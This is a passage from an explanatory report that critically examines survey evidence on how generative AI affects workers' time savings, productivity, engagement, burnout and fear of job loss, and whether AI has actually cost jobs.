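But the same pattern could appear even if extra uses did nothing. Suppose some jobs suit AI well and others don't. In the well-suited jobs, 90% of users say AI helps, however many uses they have. In the other jobs, 40% do. People in well-suited jobs also find more things to do with AI, so they make up a growing share of each group:

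| Number of uses | Share in well-suited jobs (assumed) | Share who say AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 10% | 45% |
| Three or four | 52% | 66% |
| Five or six | 76% | 78% |
| Seven or more | 100% | 90% |

In this example, the last column matches Gallup's results exactly, even though adding a use never changes anyone's answer. A marketing manager with eight uses for AI and a warehouse supervisor with one do different work, and giving the supervisor seven more uses wouldn't make their jobs alike.

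Cause and effect could also run the other way, if people who find AI helpful look for more to do with it. Kemp acknowledges both possibilities. The task survey by Bick and colleagues offers some support for the second. Among users in the same occupation who did the same number of tasks, those who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks. Workers were also more likely to use AI for one task if their other tasks were ones that people commonly use AI for. This suggests that people learn to use AI on tasks where it clearly helps and then try it on others. But early users may just be keener on technology, which the survey can't fully rule out.

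Using AI for more purposes may still cause some of the pattern Gallup found. To find out how much, an employer would have to teach extra uses of AI to randomly chosen staff and compare their output with everyone else's.

### How much time AI saves

Hours saved are easier to compare than a vague answer like "more productive." For the quarterly tracker in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving no time. In the second quarter of 2026, the savings came to 2.2% of all work hours.

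For a 40-hour week, that is:

40 hours × 60 minutes × 0.022 = 53 minutes

The 53 minutes saved per week is an average over all workers, most of whom saved nothing. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. If those users work the same hours as everyone else, they saved an average of about 135 minutes (53 ÷ 0.392), or 27 minutes a day over a five-day week.

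A job that takes an hour with generative AI would have taken about an hour and 21 minutes without it. That is a useful gain, but workers used AI for only 6.3% of the country's working hours.

The total time saved has grown mostly because more people use AI. It rose by 54%, from 1.4% of work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by 46% over the same period, so the time saved per user barely changed. Bick and colleagues found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work had stayed flat since November 2024, although FRED Blog suggests that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily".

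The time saved per hour of use doesn't seem to have grown either, which is surprising given how much the models improved. One possible reason is that the question's top answer is "more than 4" additional hours, so a programmer whose savings grew from five to 15 hours a week would give the same answer both times.

Time savings have grown faster in some occupations. In business and financial operations, they more than doubled, from 1.5% of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.2% a year later, according to Bick and colleagues. That is 77 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers in those occupations, including those who don't use AI.

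All these numbers depend on workers imagining how long a job would have taken without AI. People may forget the time they spent correcting a bad draft, or compare AI with an unusually slow day. The survey provides no obvious way to tell how large these errors are.

In November 2026, Gallup's Kemp reported that frequent users said they spent less time writing and searching for information than before they began using AI at work. Most reported no change in how much they collaborated or how much mental effort their work took. This fits how they use AI, since writing and searching are their most common uses. But frequent users are only about a third of employees, and they were judging their past habits from memory.

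Evidence from computer activity logs is more mixed. ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks employees' computer use, analyzed 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations from January 2023 to December 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026), time spent collaborating rose by 34%, multitasking by 12% and weekend work by more than 40%, while the average workday became 2% shorter. Fortune (2026) also reported that AI tools were adding to many workers' mental load and that time on some tasks had risen by as much as 346%.

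Logs have an advantage over Gallup's question because they don't depend on memory. But these trends cover three years in which much else changed in offices, and ActivTrak's figures for the average workday include people who don't use AI. The 346% is also the most extreme result for any task, so we can learn little from it about a typical worker. For frequent users, Gallup's finding of little change in collaboration is probably the better guide, though neither source can show what AI caused.

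### Who gets the benefits

The time AI saves is spread very unevenly among workers. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 workers in summer 2026, including gig workers and the self-employed. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, and this group accounted for over half of the time saved.

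| Group | Share saving at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality or service | 20% |

The education gap in time saved with AI is much smaller among AI users than among all workers, because workers with more education are more likely to use AI at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. If 59 of every 74 users with graduate degrees save at least an hour, that is about 80% of them, compared with about 67% of users who stopped at high school.

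These answers imply a higher average than the tracker's 53 minutes. If the 9% saved exactly eight hours each and the other 24% saved exactly one, the average over all workers would be 58 minutes, and many of those who saved time must have saved more. The tracker may miss some of the largest savings because of its top answer. However, Lazer and colleagues did not recruit their online sample randomly, so it may include too many enthusiastic AI users. About one to two hours a week per worker seems plausible, but it is hard to estimate a saving of eight hours reliably.

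AI users were also more likely to save at least an hour a week if they had formal training from their employer (83%, compared with 67% of those without it). Employers may offer training mainly to people whose jobs suit AI, so this gap probably overstates the effect of training.

According to Jones, AI users reported gains in speed and creativity in *The American Job Quality Study*, which Gallup and its partners released in October 2026. The study classifies a job as a "quality job" using five dimensions: finances, workplace culture and safety, chances to grow, a say in decisions, and control over schedules and workload. Of the more than 17,000 workers who took part, 41% had quality jobs. The share was 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never use it.

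This 20-point gap isn't good evidence that AI improves jobs. Chalfant reported that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly and 54% didn't use it at all, which leaves 18% who used it less often. For 41% of all employees to have quality jobs, about half of these light users must have them, almost the same share as among weekly users. If AI made jobs better, weekly users should be much more likely than light users to have quality jobs.

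That estimate is rough, because a one-point change in the overall rate would move it by more than five points, and the 41% also covers workers who aren't employees. The study could eventually give a better answer. Jobs for the Future, the nonprofit that leads it, collected the latest data in early 2026, and more than 11,000 of the participants had also taken part the year before. If the partners ask the same people about AI each year, they can check whether people's jobs improve after they start using it.

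### What executives report

Most company executives don't see an effect of AI on productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. People Matters reported that 89% saw no effect on their firm's labor productivity over the previous three years, and that more than 90% saw none on employment. The 89% figure is from the paper's March revision. Some coverage cites "over 80%", from the February version.

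American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 69% of these firms used AI when central banks and a university surveyed them between November 2025 and January 2026. If every firm that noticed an effect used AI, then about 16% of the firms using AI noticed one, which is still a small minority.

The executives expected more from the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues report that, on average, they predicted AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, because producing 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises output per worker by about 1.5%. The predicted gains are small compared with the 2.2% of their hours that workers in the American tracker say AI already saves them.

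A second survey, of nearly 750 corporate executives, found larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports positive effects on labor productivity, largest in finance and high-skill services. The *AI Survey Appendix* gives an average gain from AI investment of 1.8% in 2025 and an expected 3.0% in 2026.

If only 11% of firms gained, as in the larger survey, those firms would have needed to gain about 16% on average to produce the 1.8% average across all firms. This seems too high, so the surveys' results probably conflict. The surveys covered different countries and firms and used different questions. Executives asked to estimate the return on an AI investment may also be reluctant to answer zero.

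The researchers attribute the gains in the smaller survey mostly to higher revenue from the same labor and equipment, which they link to innovation and demand. A firm might use AI to launch a product sooner or to win customers, without saving its staff much time. If it wins those customers from a competitor, though, its gain is partly the competitor's loss, so the national figures change by less.

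Neither survey shows how AI has affected productivity in government. An agency has no sales to divide by hours worked, so even a substantial gain would be harder to detect there than in a company.

### How workers can gain while company results stay flat

The best-supported explanation is that the total gain is still small. Time savings reached about 2% of work hours by the end of 2025. In a firm with 50 employees, that equals one employee's time, spread across the whole staff. A new client or a bad quarter could easily hide a gain that size, so the chief executive would have little reason to think of AI when explaining the year's results.

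Bick and colleagues set out the arithmetic in a simple model. The gain to the whole economy is the sum, over all tasks, of three numbers multiplied together:

gain = Σ (ω × a × g)

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes those users at the task. The same formula works for a single company. Suppose writing research reports makes up 10% of a company's work, 61% of the people who write them use AI, and AI makes those users 30% more productive at it. The company's productivity then rises by only 0.10 × 0.61 × 0.30, or 1.8%, even though most of its report writers could truthfully tell Gallup that AI helps them a lot.

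The gain is even harder to see because it is spread unevenly. If 9% of workers account for over half the time saved, and many of them work in technology and finance, a typical firm has few of them. A survey that counts each firm once also gives a plumbing company as much weight as a bank. Spending is uneven too. The median firm in the *AI Survey Appendix* had 118 employees and planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, roughly $300 per employee, while the mean planned investment was $8.3 million.

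It is less clear what happens to the time workers save. Workers in the tracker estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, so an hour counts as saved even if they spent it on a break. There is some evidence that employers fill part of that time with more work. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. But extra work doesn't always produce more that customers will pay for. Faster writing can just lead to longer reports, which take other people longer to read.

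Rework could also reduce the savings. In the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers in three countries, 60% of the American respondents said they ran the same prompt through several tools because the first answer wasn't good enough. This is weak evidence, partly because the institute's findings appear on the website of Glean, a company that sells workplace AI. The survey shows that rework is common, but not that it cancels much of the gain, since running a prompt twice may take only a minute.

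Kemp favors another explanation, that organizations haven't yet redesigned their work around AI. For example, if a purchasing officer drafts a contract in one hour instead of three, but the legal department still takes two weeks to approve it, the supplier gets the contract hardly any sooner. The model by Bick and colleagues leaves out such bottlenecks because it adds up the gains from each task. Kemp's explanation is plausible and fits the low share of employees who say AI has transformed their organization. But none of these surveys compared similar firms that did and didn't reorganize.

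The effect on national productivity should be modest for the same reasons. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, time savings rose by about 0.4% of all work hours. Even if workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, that would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to US productivity growth, which has averaged roughly 2% a year over the long run. Nordqvist noted that the tracker doesn't measure output.

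AI would have a larger effect if more people used it for each task, if it helped them more when they did, or both. Adoption has plenty of room to grow, since it is below 50% for most tasks, and clerical work may have the most room. Based on what AI can do, Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists and information clerks to use it, but only 8% did. Confidential records and fixed procedures may be holding them back, and buying more licenses wouldn't remove those obstacles.

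## Are workers who use AI more engaged, more burned out or more afraid for their jobs?

Frequent AI users are more engaged than non-users where the organization has a clear AI strategy, and about equally engaged where it doesn't. They also report more burnout where there is no clear strategy, but that link is weak when researchers follow the same people over time. The link with job fears is stronger. Frequent users are more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology, and these fears grew across the workforce in 2026.

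### Engagement at its lowest since 2011

Gallup defines engagement as employees' involvement in and enthusiasm for their work and workplace. It measures this with 12 statements on topics such as knowing what is expected, having the right equipment, receiving praise and having a best friend at work. It then classifies each employee as engaged, not engaged or actively disengaged.

In the third quarter of 2026, 29% of US employees were engaged, 53% were not engaged and 18% were actively disengaged, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com's *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026). Engagement fell two points from the previous quarter, and the drop is probably real because the survey of 21,648 people had a margin of error of about one point. Engagement is now back in the range of 26% to 30% that TechSpot's *Americans are losing enthusiasm for their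 jobs* (2026) gives for 2000 to 2013.

In *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, Harter (2026) highlighted declines in agreement with two of the 12 statements. Only 46% of employees strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them, down from 49% in the first half of the year. Strong agreement that someone at work cared about them fell from 40% to 37%.

Gallup suggests that employers may be introducing AI faster than managers can explain it and support their staff, but it doesn't claim that AI caused the decline in engagement. Harter thinks physical distance may add to the problem, because engagement fell by five points among fully remote workers, two among hybrid workers and about one among on-site workers.

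The most direct evidence about AI is that employees are more engaged at organizations that have adopted it than at those that haven't. Between the second and third quarters, this gap shrank from five points to two among remote workers and from eight to two among hybrid workers, but stayed at four to five points among on-site workers.

These groups are small, however. If 2,500 respondents were fully remote and 60% of them had an employer with AI, the margin of error on the change in their lead would be nearly eight points, so a three-point change could easily be noise. On the same assumptions, engagement also fell by about three points among remote workers without AI at their organization, so something other than AI must have lowered it too. The six-point change among hybrid workers is harder to dismiss, but it would only just exceed the margin of error if 5,000 of them answered.

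The longer trend fits poorly with the idea that AI use lowers engagement:

| Period | Engaged employees | Frequent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36% | – |
| 2024 | 31% | 12% |
| Q2 2026 | 31% | 30% |
| Q3 2026 | 29% | 32% |

Engagement started falling before ChatGPT existed. It then stayed at 31% while frequent AI use rose by 18 points, and fell by two points in a quarter when frequent use rose by two. AI may have had a delayed effect, but the drop could also be a coincidence or have another cause, such as the weak job market. Gallup cites official figures showing that the United States added 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.5 million in 2024. Workers who can't easily leave a job they dislike may stay and become less engaged.

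### Why engaged workers and AI go together

In the first half of 2026, AI use was associated with higher engagement. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reported that engagement was six points higher among employees in organizations that had adopted AI. Within those organizations, it was eight points higher among employees who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, and 15 points higher among those who saw a clear AI strategy. Of those with manager support, 48% were engaged, compared with 30% of those without it. Among frequent users who had both a clear strategy and manager support, 53% were engaged.

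Gallup acknowledges that the six-point lead may reflect which industries adopt AI. For the eight-point lead, it calls AI use "more clearly the operating factor" because everyone in that comparison works for an organization with AI. But leaders use AI more than their staff, and may be more engaged because of their pay or their influence over decisions.

The higher engagement among workers whose managers support AI use has a different problem, because manager support is partly built into the definition of engagement. Several of Gallup's 12 statements are about whether someone at work cares about employees, encourages their development or discusses their progress. A manager who helps a team with AI probably also does these things, so we would expect the team to score higher on engagement even if AI made no difference.

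In a summary of research on AI's effect, Gallup also reported that 24% of employees said their workplace culture had improved and 25% said it had worsened.

### Comparing different workers

Makridis's working paper examines whether the link between AI use and wellbeing depends on a clear AI strategy. It uses only four of the 12 engagement statements, because many people had no recorded answers to the other eight. The four cover whether workers know what is expected of them, do what they do best, have someone who encourages their development, and feel that their opinions count. Workers also say how often they feel burned out, from "never" to "always". Job satisfaction is their rating of their workplace from 1 to 5.

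The calculation has this form:

outcome = γF + θS + ξ(F × S) + other factors

F is 1 for a frequent AI user and 0 for a non-user, and S is 1 for someone who reports a clear AI strategy and 0 for anyone else. Occasional users have their own terms. The difference between frequent users and non-users is γ among people who don't report a clear strategy and γ + ξ among those who do, so ξ is how much the difference changes between the two groups.

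The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. If burnout followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.115 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a ranking of 100 workers, from least to most burned out, to about 55th.

| Comparison | Outcome | Frequent use, no clear strategy (γ) | Change with a clear strategy (ξ) | Frequent use, clear strategy (γ + ξ) |
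|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different workers | Engagement | −0.014 | +0.213 | +0.199 |
| | Burnout | +0.115 | −0.074 | +0.041 |
| | Satisfaction | −0.054 | +0.144 | +0.090 |
| Same workers over time | Engagement | +0.011 | +0.064 | +0.075 |
| | Burnout | +0.047 | −0.048 | −0.001 |
| | Satisfaction | −0.036 | +0.041 | +0.005 |
| Job switchers over time | Engagement | −0.004 | +0.153 | +0.149 |
| | Burnout | +0.272 | −0.234 | +0.038 |
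| | Satisfaction | −0.235 | +0.220 | −0.015 |

When Makridis compared different workers, frequent users without a clear strategy were slightly less engaged than non-users, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They were also clearly more burned out. Frequent users with a clear strategy were noticeably more engaged than non-users, and their extra burnout was about two-thirds smaller.

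This doesn't prove that an AI strategy protects anyone from burnout, because well-run companies may both treat their staff better and explain their AI plans better. Ambitious people may also take on too much work and use a lot of AI.

### Comparing workers with themselves

Following the same people over time removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same. Suppose one worker is always enthusiastic and uses AI every day, while another is always bored and never uses it. Comparing the two would link AI use with enthusiasm, but comparing each worker with their own earlier answers would find no link, because neither of them changes.

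When Makridis made this second kind of comparison, the extra engagement that went with a clear strategy shrank from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations. That was still statistically distinguishable from zero, and it changed little when Makridis allowed for different trends in different occupations. Most of the original pattern therefore seems to reflect differences between people.

The burnout pattern was no longer statistically significant. Frequent AI use without a strategy was associated with 0.047 standard deviations more burnout, which narrowly missed the usual 95% threshold, and the reduction associated with a clear strategy could easily have been zero. A small effect could still exist. When people answer surveys inconsistently, some apparent changes in AI use never happened, and this tends to weaken this kind of comparison.

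The method also can't separate the effect of AI use from the effects of other things that change at the same time. If a worker gets a better manager, who explains the company's AI plans and also listens more, engagement may rise because of the listening. A worker having a good month may also be more likely to call the company's strategy clear.

In organizations without a clear strategy, the same workers gave lower ratings for having the materials and equipment they needed when they were using AI frequently than when they weren't (−0.093 standard deviations), while in organizations with one, the ratings were slightly higher (+0.057). Perhaps organizations with a strategy are more likely to pay for good AI tools, while workers elsewhere make do with free ones.

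Trust in leadership matters far more than AI use. When a worker's trust rose by one standard deviation, engagement was 0.42 standard deviations higher and burnout was 0.28 lower. Under a clear strategy, the difference in engagement between frequent use and non-use was only 0.075.

### Workers who changed jobs

People who change employers offer another test, because their workplace itself changes, not just their opinion of it. Gallup doesn't record who employs its panel members, so Makridis inferred a change of employer whenever someone's reported time with their employer dropped by more than a year between surveys.

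Among these workers, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout and 0.235 standard deviations less job satisfaction. A clear strategy appeared to offset most of both differences. Makridis describes the burnout and satisfaction patterns as strongest in this group.

But the estimates are very uncertain. They come from 3,538 to 3,782 survey answers, compared with more than 44,000 for the full comparison over time. The 95% confidence interval for the change in burnout associated with a strategy runs from −0.53 to +0.06, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or none. About 23% of the job switchers' answers reported a clear strategy. If half of those came from frequent users, the key group would provide only about 400 answers.

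A new job also changes a worker's pay, hours, colleagues and manager, and a company with a clear AI strategy may be a better place to work for other reasons.

### Two measures of job fear

Gallup asks about job fears in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

Gallup's workforce survey asks workers how likely it is that technology, including AI, will eliminate their current job within five years. In the first quarter of 2026, 18% said this was very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025. The figure was 23% in organizations that had adopted AI, which implies about 15% among all other workers. It was 32% in finance and 31% in technology, two of the industries where AI use is highest. The rise is recent, since Gallup found in 2025 that employees were no more likely than two years earlier to expect to be replaced soon.

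In a separate poll, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, September 2026). The share varied between 13% and 17% until 2021 and reached 22% in 2023, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*.

The 18% and 27% don't show that fear rose by nine points between February and August, because the first survey measured how likely people thought job loss was and the second measured worry. People can worry about something they think is unlikely. A programmer who sees a one-in-four chance of losing their job might call that "not too likely" in the first survey and still report being worried in the second.

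The worry poll is also much smaller. *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says 1,200 adults were surveyed from 3 to 24 August. If about 600 of them had jobs, the margin of error on the one-year change would be about five points, or more after weighting. The seven-point rise is probably real, but its true size could be quite different. Worry was much more common among people aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among older people (19%).

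Hartley and colleagues instead asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20%. This is close to Gallup's 18% but measures something different, because it is an average of everyone's guesses. More than half of those who didn't use AI at work put their own risk below 5%, while a minority gave very high numbers.

The average also looks too high. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%, or about 24% over two years. For the average to be right, AI would have to account for most of that risk, unless workers have become much more pessimistic since.

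### Why frequent users are more afraid

In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis found that in most surveys since 2023, frequent AI users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Only about 3% to 4% of all workers chose "very likely" in most surveys, whereas the 18% figure also includes those who chose "somewhat likely".

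Frequent AI users see a higher risk of losing their jobs partly because they tend to have jobs in which AI can do more of the work. But Hartley and colleagues found that even among AI users in the same broad occupational group with similar personal characteristics, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in perceived job-loss risk.

Fear also varied with what workers used AI for. Among users with below-median fear, 48.5% used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful half. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job, while those who use it for drafts see it as a helper. The fear may also come first, leading workers to learn to use AI to protect themselves from being replaced.

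Makridis argues that managers can reduce this fear. The link between frequent use and fear was 11.1 percentage points smaller among workers who felt their organization cared about their wellbeing, including when Makridis followed the same workers over time. Good management may explain this difference, but a company about to cut jobs may also make its staff feel less cared for.

Fear of losing a job is more strongly linked to wellbeing than AI use is. When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 higher than when the same workers didn't think so. They were also 4.1 points more likely to be actively looking for another job. Fear may cause some of this, but a bad period at work could also make someone more pessimistic about the future.

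### Hiring and cuts, as employees see them

In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked employees whether their organization was expanding or reducing its workforce. Kemp reported that both were more common in AI-adopting organizations:

| Organization | Hiring and expanding | Letting people go and shrinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 34% | 23% | +11 points |
| Without AI | 28% | 16% | +12 points |
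| With AI, 10,000 or more employees | 30% | 33% | −3 points |
| Without AI, 10,000 or more employees | 36% | 23% | +13 points |

Overall, workers reported hiring more often than cuts, by almost the same margin at organizations with and without AI. The largest organizations with AI were the only group where workers reported cuts more often than hiring, by three points. That difference could be due to chance if about 3,000 respondents worked at those organizations. The contrast with large organizations without AI is probably too large to be due to chance.

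These answers don't show how many jobs organizations added or cut. Someone at a company that laid off 1% of its staff could give the same answer as someone at a company that laid off 20%. Employees may also know little about what happens outside their own department, and thousands of people at the same company can report the same round of layoffs.

The answers also don't show why employers made cuts. Large organizations with AI include many technology companies. They probably also include federal agencies, which lost staff in 2025 for political reasons. A company in financial trouble might both cut jobs and adopt AI to save money.

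Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reported Gallup's finding that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less. This gives workers only a weak reason to start using AI, because about 54% of all employees used it that rarely at the end of 2025. In mid-2024 the figure was 73%, so if many of the laid-off workers lost their jobs around then, they may have used AI more than average. Non-users are also more common in retail and other industries with different layoff rates, which could explain some of the gap.

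### Has AI actually cost jobs?

Hartley and colleagues ran one of the stronger tests of whether workers' fears have come true. They checked whether job postings and job losses changed differently after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 in occupations more exposed to language models than in less exposed ones. They measured exposure using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which don't depend on how much people actually use AI. For example, if postings fell by 12% in highly exposed occupations and by 10% in others, only the extra two percentage points would count as a possible effect of AI.

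The study found no statistically clear effect of predicted AI use on job postings or on the share of workers who became unemployed each month. For every ten-point increase in an occupation's predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, with a standard error of the same size. The share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12.

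Hartley and colleagues conclude that the data rule out anything close to the mass displacement people fear. That conclusion is reasonable for the period they studied, but the data are also consistent with substantial harm. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed in a typical month, and the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points, which would raise that rate by a third.

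The result for postings also depends on how the researchers measure exposure. With a measure from the AI company Anthropic, based largely on how people actually use AI, postings fell by a statistically significant 11%. Hartley and colleagues trust this result less because struggling employers may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that had other causes.

They also cite Hyman and colleagues' 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims, which likewise found little sign of AI-related layoffs overall. But several other studies they cite found fewer jobs for young and entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. An average across all ages could hide such losses, especially if employers hire fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing staff.

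The postings data end in February 2025 and the job-loss data in November 2025. Gallup recorded the increases in both measures of job fear after that, so the study can't show whether workers in 2026 were reacting to real job losses.
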